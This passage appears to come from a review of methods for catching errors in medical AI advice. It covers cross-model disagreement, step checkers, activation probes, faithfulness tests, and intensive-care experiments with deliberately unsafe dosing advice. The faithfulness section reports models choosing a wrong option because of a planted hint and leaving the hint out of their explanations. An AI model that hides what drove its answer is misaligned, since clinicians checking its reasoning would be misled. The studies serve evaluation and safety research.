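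The second model can help flag errors without writing an answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how improbable each token of the first model's answer was under a second model. On general multiple-choice questions, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. All the models were small. Comparing answers that the models write out can work better, but takes ten to a hundred times as much computation.

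In tests on medical tasks, agreement between models is informative but does not guarantee a correct answer. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed on a diagnosis, they were right 91.3% of the time on one data set and 77.6% on another. In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 extracted findings from pathology reports and made the same error in 14% of cases. Comparing the two models' answers could not have flagged these errors.

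Newer models make fewer errors, but they may have more of those errors in common. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in February 2026 on 100 questions, each in English and Turkish. Of the 1,000 answers, 977 were right. Five questions were answered wrong more than once, and for each of them all the wrong answers were the same option.

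The researchers conclude that a second model may offer limited protection on such questions. However, at least half of the ten answers to every question were right, so comparing all five models would have revealed disagreement on every question that any of them got wrong. A hospital that consults only one other model faces more risk, because that model might share the error. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, a 2026 study of 233 questions, found less overlap. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each right at least 96% of the time, and the last two tended to fail on different questions. Both studies recorded so few errors that it is hard to estimate how often current models fail together.

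Giving several models the same background information can make their agreement a less reliable sign that they are right. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, asked 34 models 169 radiology questions, first without and then with a shared report that software had compiled from a radiology reference source. The report improved accuracy on average, for example from 79% to 87% for GPT-5.2 and from 82% to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the number of questions on which at least 80% of the models agreed and fewer than 40% were right rose from one to three. On one question, the share of models with the right answer fell by 74 percentage points. A hospital that wants an independent check should therefore give the second model the patient's data but not the first model's background material.

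None of these studies used a signal during patients' care or tested one on intensive care records. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) proposes a diagnostic system that would send cases with high semantic entropy for additional review. A trial in Lahore has already shown doctors a cross-model rating.

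## Written reasoning: whether checking a language model's steps reveals its errors

Semantic entropy and comparisons between models use only final answers. Language models can also write out the steps that lead to an answer (written reasoning, or chain of thought), which gives a doctor or a second model more to check. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) checked 1,422 GPT-4 responses that included written reasoning for faulty steps.

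### GPT-4's reading of cancer notes

The team, based mainly at the Mayo Clinic, began with 40 notes on patients with breast or pancreatic cancer at a California hospital. GPT-4 answered 15 questions about each note, giving 600 responses. Two annotators looked for the first point where each response departed from sound clinical reasoning, and sorted the errors by type. Nearly all were reasoning errors, which fell into two groups.

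| Group | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False association | Factual error | A step relies on a false fact |
| False association | Anchoring bias | A step puts too much weight on one piece of information |
| False association | Chart context error | The layout of the note leads to a distorted reading |
| Missing step | Confirmation bias | No step checks whether the information fits the answer |
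| Missing step | Premature closure | The answer is appropriate but lacks enough evidence |
| Missing step | Stark omission | The response ignores information that the answer needs |

The few remaining errors were failures of comprehension, such as misreading the question. Several names in the table come from research on doctors' mistakes, but here they only describe patterns in text. Labeling a step "anchoring bias" does not show that GPT-4 went wrong for the same reason a doctor would.

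The team then applied the same categories to 822 responses about 24 Mayo patients with prostate cancer, after removing the doctors' own assessments and plans from the notes. Of these responses, 23.1% contained an error and 19.7% contained a reasoning error. The error rate was 27.4% in the first 600 responses, even though the questions for those responses mostly asked GPT-4 to extract facts from the note.

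In 487 of the prostate cancer responses, GPT-4 recommended what to do next. Reviewers rated each recommendation from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (optimal) and compared it with American cancer guidelines. Recommendations with reasoning errors scored lower and departed from the guidelines more often. Kenaston and colleagues suggest that hospitals could monitor the quality of written reasoning as an early warning of unsafe advice.

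This link is partly guaranteed, because the annotators judged the whole response and bad advice nearly always contains a bad step, even if only the last one. Checking the steps could give an early warning only if the fault were visible in a step before the advice itself.

The team also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and classify the errors in the first set of responses. Depending on the model and the instructions, the models' labels matched the human label for 25% to 44% of the 120 responses that counted as wrong, and for 87% to 95% of those that counted as correct. Some mismatches were errors that a model detected but put in a different category, so the models detected errors more often than the 25% to 44% range suggests. That range is still too low for a hospital to rely on the models' classifications, and the type of error matters because some types were much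 more harmful than others.

### Labelling each step

A second model can judge a whole response, or it can check each step. A step checker labels every step right or wrong, so a doctor can see where the reasoning failed. In an invented example, a patient has pneumonia and low blood pressure, and the record lists a life-threatening reaction to penicillin.

| Step | Written reasoning | Correct label |
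|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fever, a new shadow on the chest X-ray and low blood pressure suggest septic shock from pneumonia. | Right |
| 2 | The patient needs a broad-spectrum antibiotic without delay. | Right |
| 3 | The record lists no drug allergies. | Wrong |
| 4 | Piperacillin-tazobactam covers the likely bacteria. | Right |
| 5 | Start piperacillin-tazobactam. | Wrong |

Piperacillin is a penicillin, so the advice is dangerous for this patient, although it would be reasonable for most patients with this illness. A checker can find the error by comparing step 3 with the patient's record, but not by reading the five steps alone, because they are consistent with one another. Finding other errors requires outside knowledge. If step 4 had named a drug that does not work against these bacteria, a checker could not find the mistake using the patient's record, but might find it using a medical reference.

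Researchers must also decide how to label steps that follow from an earlier error. Step 5 is wrong as advice for this patient, but it follows logically from steps 3 and 4. Some studies would count it as an error and others only step 3, so their detection rates are not directly comparable.

### MedPRMBench: errors written on purpose

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a large test for step checkers. It pairs each of 6,500 medical questions, mostly from exams and published cases, with a correct chain of steps and a corrupted one. Language models wrote errors of 14 specified types, including changing a number, inventing a finding, ignoring the patient's circumstances and removing a safety check. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. When physicians labelled some of the chains independently, they agreed on about 85% of steps, so the reference labels are uncertain.

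The main score averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognizing right ones. An F1 score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. This table shows results for four of the models on the corrupted chains. The 75% for GPT-5.4 is an estimate from its other results.

| Model | Wrong steps found | Right steps accepted | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
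| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | About 75% | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |

QwQ-32B found the most wrong steps of the four, but only because it marked nearly every step as wrong. GPT-5.4 had the best score of the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues tested without special training, but it marked about a quarter of the right steps as wrong, which would be about two false alarms in a ten-step chain with one error.

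The trained model is much smaller than GPT-5.4 and did better overall. It flagged the first error in 92.3% of corrupted chains and raised a false alarm in 2.0% of correct ones. If one chain in ten contained such an error, then out of 1,000 chains the model would flag at least 92 of the 100 faulty ones and 18 of the 900 correct ones, so about 84% of the flagged chains would be faulty. Most of the error flags described so far have a far lower positive predictive value.

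A hospital should not expect the same performance, because the model was trained on nearly 7,000 questions whose errors came from the same process as those in the test. The corrupted chains also contained about three wrong steps each, which gave the model several chances to notice a problem. On two tests of mathematical reasoning, the model found 53% and 25% of the wrong steps. Some of that drop must come from the change of subject, but some may come from differences in how the errors arose.

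The results also varied with the source of the original steps. The trained model found 81% of wrong steps in chains based on experts' explanations and 69% in chains based on a language model's text. The second figure is more relevant to checking a language model's advice.

Missing steps were harder to detect than false statements. The trained model detected 97.5% of altered numbers, but only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. An omission leaves no false sentence to mark. In the invented case, a chain that left out step 3 would contain no false statement about allergies, but the advice would be just as dangerous.

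### Looking up evidence before judging

A checker can also search medical texts before it decides. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a verifier called Med-TIV to do this. It reads a chain, searches medical abstracts and textbooks, reads the passages it retrieves, and can search again before giving a verdict on the whole chain. It learned from 20,000 examples labelled only as correct or faulty, so experts did not have to mark every step.

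The team tested Med-TIV by using it to choose between answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered each question up to 32 times. They discarded the answers whose reasoning Med-TIV judged faulty and took the most common answer among the rest. On the American medical exam questions in the MedQA collection, this raised accuracy from 61.0% for a single answer to 75.3%. A majority vote without Med-TIV reached 66.4%, so Med-TIV added about nine percentage points.

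The gain was much smaller with a stronger model. Qwen2.5-32B scored 73.2% with a single answer, 75.3% with a majority vote and 76.0% with Med-TIV. Search contributed less than training did. In a separate comparison using the smaller model, a verifier trained without search reached 69.6% and one with search reached 70.5%.

These figures measure how much a verifier improves the final choice of answer. They do not include its sensitivity or positive predictive value, which a doctor would need to know before relying on it to check a single recommendation.

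### PULSE: a warning from inside the model

Planted errors may be easier to recognize than a model's own mistakes. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that two open models made naturally while answering medical questions. Its method, PULSE, is a probe like those in the previous section, but it judges individual steps instead of final answers.

A language model computes its activations layer by layer. PULSE averages them over each reasoning step and measures how much their direction and size change from one layer to the next. The changes tended to be more erratic in steps with factual errors. For one of the models, a small neural network turns 36 such measurements into a probability that the step is wrong.

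On medical questions, PULSE distinguished wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.75 for Llama 3.1-8B. A measure based on the models' uncertainty about each word scored 0.63 and 0.54. Without further training, PULSE scored 0.73 and 0.79 on biology questions.

An AUROC of 0.74 still allows many false alarms. At the team's threshold, PULSE flagged 86% of Qwen's wrong steps, but also about 48% of its right ones. About half of the flagged steps were wrong, and the share was that high partly because 36% of all steps in the test contained an error. The step labels came from a GPT model that knew the correct answer, and people checked only some of them.

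Such a flag raises too many false alarms to be a practical alert for doctors, but software can use it to trigger searches, because a needless search does little harm. Zhao and colleagues had the model look up facts and rewrite each step that PULSE flagged. On difficult published cases, Qwen's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 58.8% with about three searches per question. A system that searched at every step used more than four searches per question and reached 53.9%. Like other probes, PULSE needs an open model.

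### Testing whether the steps produced the answer

A chain of reasoning can pass every check and still misrepresent why the model gave its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. Researchers usually test it by changing something and asking the model again.

A removal test on the invented case would involve deleting step 3 and letting the model finish from the remaining steps. If it still recommended piperacillin-tazobactam, it did not need that step to reach its answer. An alteration test would involve changing the patient's record, for example by deleting the penicillin reaction, and asking the model for new reasoning. If neither the steps nor the answer changed, the model had probably not used the allergy information.

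In the largest medical study of this kind, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on four collections of multiple-choice questions. They altered clinical details in the questions, for instance by replacing "reports fever" with "does not report fever" or "mild" with "severe", or by changing the patient's age or sex. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama 3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer.

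The team then recorded whether the new detail appeared in the chain and whether the answer changed. The table gives the results for the 11 open models. The figures in the right-hand column and top row, together with the reported 72.9%, account for all the altered questions.

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| New detail appears in the chain | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| New detail does not appear | 72.9% | 16.6% |

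In nearly three-quarters of cases, the change showed up in neither the steps nor the answer. This figure excludes the three commercial models, for which the team had stored only the answers.

Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original correct answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A doctor who would give the same drug to a man or a woman might not mention the patient's sex either. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful chain should still reflect a meaningful clinical change. This is fair when "fever" becomes "no fever", but less so when the detail is irrelevant to the question.

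Two further tests do not depend on whether the chain mentions a detail. In the first, the team deleted, reordered or altered steps in the chains and asked the models to continue. Accuracy typically stayed the same, and for 11 of the 14 models it moved by no more than 1.6 percentage points. In the second, the models answered without any written reasoning, which also made little difference for the typical open model. The models could still see the original question when they continued a damaged chain, so they may have solved it again. Most of the models were also small, and the results may not hold for larger models trained to reason at length.

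### Removing the evidence that a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. Each model had to support every reasoning step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

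When a model had first answered a question wrongly, removals often led it to the right answer. Afolabi and colleagues read this as a likely sign of unfaithful explanations. But each model had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly, and a model whose answers vary between attempts can get such a question right the second time even if nothing is removed.

Their experiment with hints is stronger evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the models' answers. When they added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

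In September 2026, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, reported a similar removal test on six models and 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed in 23.3% of cases. They concluded that three common signs of reliability are misleading guides to faithfulness:

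- **Accuracy:** removing a cited concept changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones.
- **Consistency:** the more often a model repeated its answer, the less often a removal changed it (a correlation of −0.47).
- **Consensus:** pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited.

Random variation in the model's answers may be a simpler explanation for the first two results. If a model randomly gives its usual answer 70% of the time and one other answer 30% of the time, two attempts at the same unchanged question will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). For a model that gives its usual answer 98% of the time, the figure is only 4%. An uncertain model would therefore look more faithful in this test simply because its answers vary more. The same problem may also affect the paper's worked example, in which removing "DiGeorge syndrome" changed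 the answer although the case as printed never mentions that syndrome.

The third result is also hard to interpret. One model's lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it was asked the same question repeatedly. An overlap of 9% between two different models is therefore within the range for a single model. The study gives good reason not to treat accuracy or agreement as proof of a faithful explanation, but it does not establish that accurate and consistent models are less faithful.

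### Answers with more than one reason

A general objection to removal tests is that an answer can survive the loss of one reason because others support it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, give the example of a man who develops a net-like skin rash and kidney injury two weeks after a heart catheter procedure. He also has a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. A model diagnosed cholesterol crystals blocking small arteries. Without the step about eosinophils, a doctor would probably still make the same diagnosis from the procedure, the rash and the kidney injury.

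Basu and Chakraborty deleted one written step at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. Deleting a step changed fewer than 2% of one Claude Opus 4.6 version's answers to 486 medical questions. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed 24% of answers to the medical questions and between 74% and 88% of answers on five non-medical tasks. Written steps evidently affect the answer much more for some models and tasks than for others.

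They reject the idea that redundant reasons explain the low figures. They argue that if a model had k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step would change the answer at most 1/k of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, deleting a step changed its answer only 0.1% of the time. They say the model would need at least 1,000 routes for redundancy to explain this.

This argument does not work because the formula sets a maximum on the number of routes, not a minimum. A rate of 0.1% is compatible with any number up to 1,000, and two routes are enough to bring the rate to zero. If the rash and the kidney injury are each enough for the diagnosis, deleting either one leaves the other, so the answer never changes.

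Researchers could test for redundancy directly by removing several reasons at once. If a model cites three findings and keeps its diagnosis after all three are removed from both the question and the chain, redundancy among those findings cannot explain the unchanged diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues and Bolla and colleagues both recommend that future studies remove several items at once.

### False steps that did not cause the answer

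Checking written steps is useful even if they don't faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. In an example from MedPRMBench, a chain of reasoning includes an invented result for a tumour marker blood test but still reaches the correct diagnosis. Deleting the invented result might not change the answer, but a doctor could copy it into the notes or cancel the real test because of it.

A checker may also catch a wrong answer when the text omits its true cause. Suppose a hint leads a model to choose the wrong drug, and the model writes a justification that does not mention the hint. The checker cannot discover the hint, but the justification still has to connect the patient's condition to the wrong drug, so it will usually contain a false statement, a weak inference or a gap.

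Omissions are the most worrying of these errors, since a model can often justify a wrong answer with true statements by leaving out the evidence against it. They were among the errors most strongly linked to harmful advice in the Mayo study, and among the hardest for the trained checker in MedPRMBench to find.

### Two views of written reasoning

Critics of written reasoning think that doctors should not treat it as an explanation. Xu and colleagues call it "a documentation surface, not a causal record". These critics consider fluent reasoning dangerous because it looks like evidence of how the model reached its answer, so a doctor who finds the steps sensible may trust an answer that had another cause. The hints that models left unmentioned support this concern.

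Kenaston and colleagues want the soundness of the steps to be a central test of any clinical model, because a model that reaches a correct answer through bad reasoning may get the next patient wrong. The results for o4-mini suggest that the steps affect some models' answers. Even Xu and colleagues accept that a chain of reasoning that did not cause the answer could help a reader check it. They call such a chain "decorative", and call it "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what produced the answer. Their tests do not establish that the chains do this.

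The two views concern different uses of written reasoning. Predicting how a model will treat the next patient requires a hospital to know what drives the model's answers, and current written reasoning is a poor guide to that. A doctor checking advice about the present patient needs to know whether the stated facts are true, whether they support the advice and whether anything important is missing. Bolla and colleagues aptly describe explanations as "hypotheses about reasoning rather than evidence of reasoning".

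For this second use, a checker should have the full patient record and list what the advice depends on, such as allergies, kidney function and current drugs, before reading the model's steps. It could then detect that the penicillin reaction is missing from the chain. None of the step checkers described here works this way, and their developers tested them on exam questions and published cases instead of intensive care records. Experiments with clinicians have tested whether doctors themselves notice faulty steps.

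## Intensive care doctors given safe and unsafe sepsis advice

If no automatic check catches a faulty recommendation, the patient's safety depends on the doctor noticing the fault. A team at Imperial College London, including developers of the AI Clinician, tested how well intensive care doctors do this. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes how 38 doctors in a simulated ward responded to dosing advice, some of it deliberately dangerous.

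### Six patients in a simulated ward

Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, all represented by a mannequin that the doctor could examine. The room also had a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave standard answers to questions.

After assessing a patient, the doctor prescribed a dose of fluid and a dose of norepinephrine for the next hour, and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor prescribed again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically. This answer helped show whether the doctor thought the doses were unsafe or only preferred different ones.

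The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe. "Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. In one case, the advice was to cut norepinephrine from 0.14 to 0.02 µg/kg/min, even though the patient's shock was getting worse and the dose had been rising. In another, the advice was to greatly increase norepinephrine for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment.

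### How often doctors stopped the advice

| Doctor's response | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Did either or both | 92% | Not reported |

According to the paper's summary, clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, but only the first figure includes doctors who just asked for a second opinion. Counted the same way, the figure for safe advice must be at least 36%, the share of doctors who asked for a second opinion, and could be as high as 65%.

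The team assumes that a senior colleague would probably have rejected the unsafe doses. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Doctors had asked for help with 40% of patients before they saw any advice, so some requests were probably about the patient rather than the AI.

Doctors would have let the machine carry out about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in about 6 of those cases they did not ask for help.

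As error detectors, the doctors had a sensitivity of 83% and a positive predictive value of about 59%, because they stopped roughly 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones. A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe. If only 5% were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, the positive predictive value would fall to about 13%. Stopping safe advice may do little harm when the doctor's own dose is just as good. But a system meant to improve on doctors' decisions cannot do so if they often refuse its good advice.

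Doctors with less than five years' intensive care experience asked for a second opinion more often than their seniors (70% against 28%). The two groups stopped or referred similar shares of unsafe recommendations (94% and 91%). The team suggests that junior doctors might use some of these tools only when they can reach a senior colleague.

For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had at first stopped the unsafe advice but then agreed to let it go ahead. A real nurse who knew the patient might be more persuasive. Such a nurse might also be the first to notice a dangerous dose, but the experiment did not test this.

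### How far the advice moved the dose

A doctor can refuse to let a machine give a dose and still be influenced by it. The doctors changed their prescriptions for 105 of the 228 patients they saw. The team measured the AI's influence as

(final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

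The same share can mean a much larger change in dose when the advice is extreme. Suppose a doctor first prescribes norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min. If the AI advises 0.15 and the doctor moves to 0.11, the influence is 0.2. If it advises 0.50 and the doctor moves to 0.18, the influence is still 0.2, but the change is eight times as large. In the experiment, norepinephrine doses shifted by an average of 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice, but fluid doses shifted more after safe advice, by an average of 80 ml per hour compared with 40 after unsafe advice.

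The doctors' final prescriptions were still far from the unsafe advice. Among the 19 doctors in the companion paper, the final norepinephrine dose differed from the unsafe advice by an average of 0.30 µg/kg/min and from the safe advice by an average of 0.04. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which would give a colleague the chance to correct the dose.

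It is hard to judge whether the smaller shifts were improvements, because the doctors disagreed with one another before they saw any advice. Those 19 doctors' first fluid prescriptions differed from the group average by a mean of 217 ml per hour, well above the average shift after either kind of advice.

The group had already studied this prescribing task in 2023 using written vignettes, and AI advice significantly shifted the doctors' final doses there too. Nagendran and colleagues add that doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict their behaviour well in that study. The simulation came closer to real work, though recruitment was harder because doctors had to attend in person.

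### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore glasses that tracked their eyes, and the tracking worked for 19 of the 38. The team counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 when it was safe.

The doctors did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The team sees no sign that they went back to the patient's data to work out what was wrong. They may not have needed to. An extreme recommendation would have stood out immediately because they had just assessed the patient and chosen their own dose. A subtler error, such as advice that overlooks an allergy, may be visible only to someone who returns to the record, and the experiment provides no evidence that doctors would do so.

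The four explanations appeared together, in the corners of the screen. The last column compares the time doctors spent looking at each with the time expected by chance for an area of that size.

| Explanation | Content | Gaze relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of alternatives | How much better the AI rated its advice than other doses | 4.2 |
| Predicted mortality | How a change of dose would affect short-term mortality | 5.3 |
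| Important inputs | The five measurements with the most influence | 3.3 |
| Training examples | The three past examples with the most influence | 6.1 |

Fixations on the explanations averaged 75 with safe advice and 94 with unsafe advice, a 25% increase that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to rescue doctors from bad advice, but they acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect a difference reliably.

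The explanations were also identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so nothing in them was specific to the unsafe dose. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a more specific explanation would have exposed the error, and it had no comparison group that received advice without explanations.

After the experiment, doctors gave the explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.2 out of 4. The training examples received 1.4, even though they had attracted the most gaze for their size. Doctors' ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four explanations. The team takes this as a reason not to rely on what doctors say about explanations. But a long look may reflect effort more than usefulness, since the training examples were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a chart.

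### Why errors in ordinary care may be harder to catch

The team made the unsafe doses extreme so that most intensive care doctors would consider them wrong, and says the results may therefore overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A moderately high recommendation would be harder to recognize as unsafe, especially since doctors vary so much in what they prescribe.

Other parts of the experiment probably made the doctors more careful than usual. They knew the AI had been tested only on past data. For every patient, the researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the advice, which suggested that some of it might need stopping. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses connected to a laptop in a backpack, so they could hardly forget they were being observed. They had no time limit and no other patients to care for. On a night shift, a doctor whose system has given sensible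 advice for weeks may check the advice less closely.

The doctors also chose a dose before seeing the AI's, which gave them something to compare the advice with. A hospital could deliberately use the same order, because a doctor who sees the AI's dose first may never form an independent opinion.

The task may have been harder than real care. Intensive care doctors normally set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the drug, so choosing hourly doses was unfamiliar. In the study, they also made only one decision per patient and could not wait to see how the patient responded.

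The 95% interval for stopping unsafe advice, 75% to 91%, is too narrow because it treats the 76 decisions as independent, although each doctor made two of them. The eye-tracking results come from half the sample, and only 32% of that half were senior doctors, compared with 55% of all participants.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

The Imperial doctors could only stop a recommendation or let it proceed. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how clinicians use such advice when they can change it. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, rebuilt the AI Clinician with MIMIC-IV data and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians, who thought aloud while planning treatment for four real patients from the database.

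The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians usually did for similar patients. Each participant treated the first patient without AI. They saw a written recommendation for the second patient, and a recommendation with a SHAP chart for the third. For the fourth, the SHAP chart was replaced by a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the model's estimate of their value. The researchers identified four patterns in the recordings.

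| Pattern | Clinicians | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The advice changed none of their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted, adjusted or postponed parts of the advice |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of the advice every time |

One clinician who negotiated did not object to a small dose of norepinephrine, but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug a couple of hours later if the patient did not improve. A study that recorded only acceptance or rejection would misclassify this decision. It would also be hard to tell afterwards whether the AI's advice had been tested, because the patient would have received a treatment that neither the AI nor the clinician had originally proposed.

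Participants' decisions matched the AI's advice 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% of the time when they didn't. Seeing the advice also reduced their agreement with the choice most senior doctors had made without AI, from 63% to 50%. These changes were not statistically significant, but they suggest that advice can change a doctor's decision without making it match the AI's. Participants who saw the advice departed from the senior doctors' usual choice in 36 decisions, only 6 of which fully matched the AI's.

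The explanations did not increase agreement with the advice, but participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when a SHAP chart accompanied the text. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system may explain part of the higher rating.

The chart was also easy to misread. It showed why the model had placed the patient in a group of similar states, not why it recommended a treatment for that group. One participant asked why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood, a measure related to kidney function, would favour fluids over vasopressors, and then rejected the advice. A doctor who misreads the chart this way may reject good advice, or accept bad advice, because of a link between a measurement and a treatment that the model did not make.

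Some objections were better founded. The model could recommend 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven participants wanted bedside information that the model did not have, such as the results of an ultrasound scan or of raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help. Such tests could reveal an error that no one could find in the record.

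### What a display leads doctors to consider

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the group studied smaller pieces of information instead of recommendations. The researchers followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 fellows (doctors in the last stage of specialist training) to plan treatment for four complicated sepsis patients, three with an AI display and one without. The displays used the 100 most similar past patients to show, for example, what was unusual about the case, how often doctors chose each treatment, or how patients fared after it.

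An AI system can influence treatment by mentioning an option, even if it never recommends it. One patient needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Every AI display about his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid through the kidneys. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and 9 of those prescribed them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. The patient's actual doctors had not given any at that point, and it is not known which course was better.

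Another display did prompt doctors to go back to the record. It flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease as unusual, although her latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five fellows who saw this spent extra time looking for other signs of heart trouble. They decided the old problem had resolved and she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre. The display's list of typical features had no visible effect on anyone's reasoning. In the Imperial experiment, the explanations did not point to anything in the chart that needed checking, which may be why the doctors there did not return to it.

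Displays that linked treatments to outcomes were riskier. They compared similar patients who had received different treatments, and the paper describes no further adjustment for why doctors had chosen those treatments. Confounding by indication could therefore make withholding treatment look good, as it did in the AI Clinician's evaluation. For two of the patients, the displays favoured giving neither fluid nor vasopressors, and many fellows rejected this.

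They were less critical when the comparison favoured a treatment they already found plausible. One fellow chose diuretics partly because the prediction rested on data from 100 patients. Others were surprised by a recommendation, thought of a medical reason for it and then followed it. This can be good reasoning, since the AI may have drawn attention to something real. But a knowledgeable doctor can also find a plausible reason for wrong advice.

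Sivaraman and colleagues argue that designers should judge each piece of information by how it affects doctors' reasoning, not only by whether doctors accept the AI's advice. Their study supports using this approach to assess influence, but it does not show which displays lead to better decisions, because the cases had no known right answer and only five or six fellows saw each combination of patient and display.

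### Conflicting explanations and what clinicians ask for

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The researchers showed them two cases in which the tool had correctly predicted deterioration. In the first case, one method listed the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm as the main reason, while the other did not list it. In the second, both methods listed it but ranked it differently.

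Most participants were not troubled by the disagreement as long as the prediction was right. Twelve of the 14 said that an alert should lead staff to review the patient and weigh the explanation with everything else they know. That is sensible for an alarm of this kind, because a nurse who goes to the bedside can discover the real problem even if the displayed reason is wrong.

But the participants saw only correct predictions. At the bedside, staff do not yet know whether a prediction is correct, and a conflict between explanations might be one of the few signs that something is wrong. The findings also apply less well to treatment advice. If a system recommends more norepinephrine because of a misread blood pressure, that reason affects whether anyone should follow the advice.

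Twelve participants also said they trust a system more when it agrees with their own thinking. Such agreement offers little protection when the doctor and the system make the same mistake. Rahman concludes that explanations matter most at first and become less important as users gain experience with a tool. This remains an expectation drawn from interviews, because the study did not follow anyone over time.

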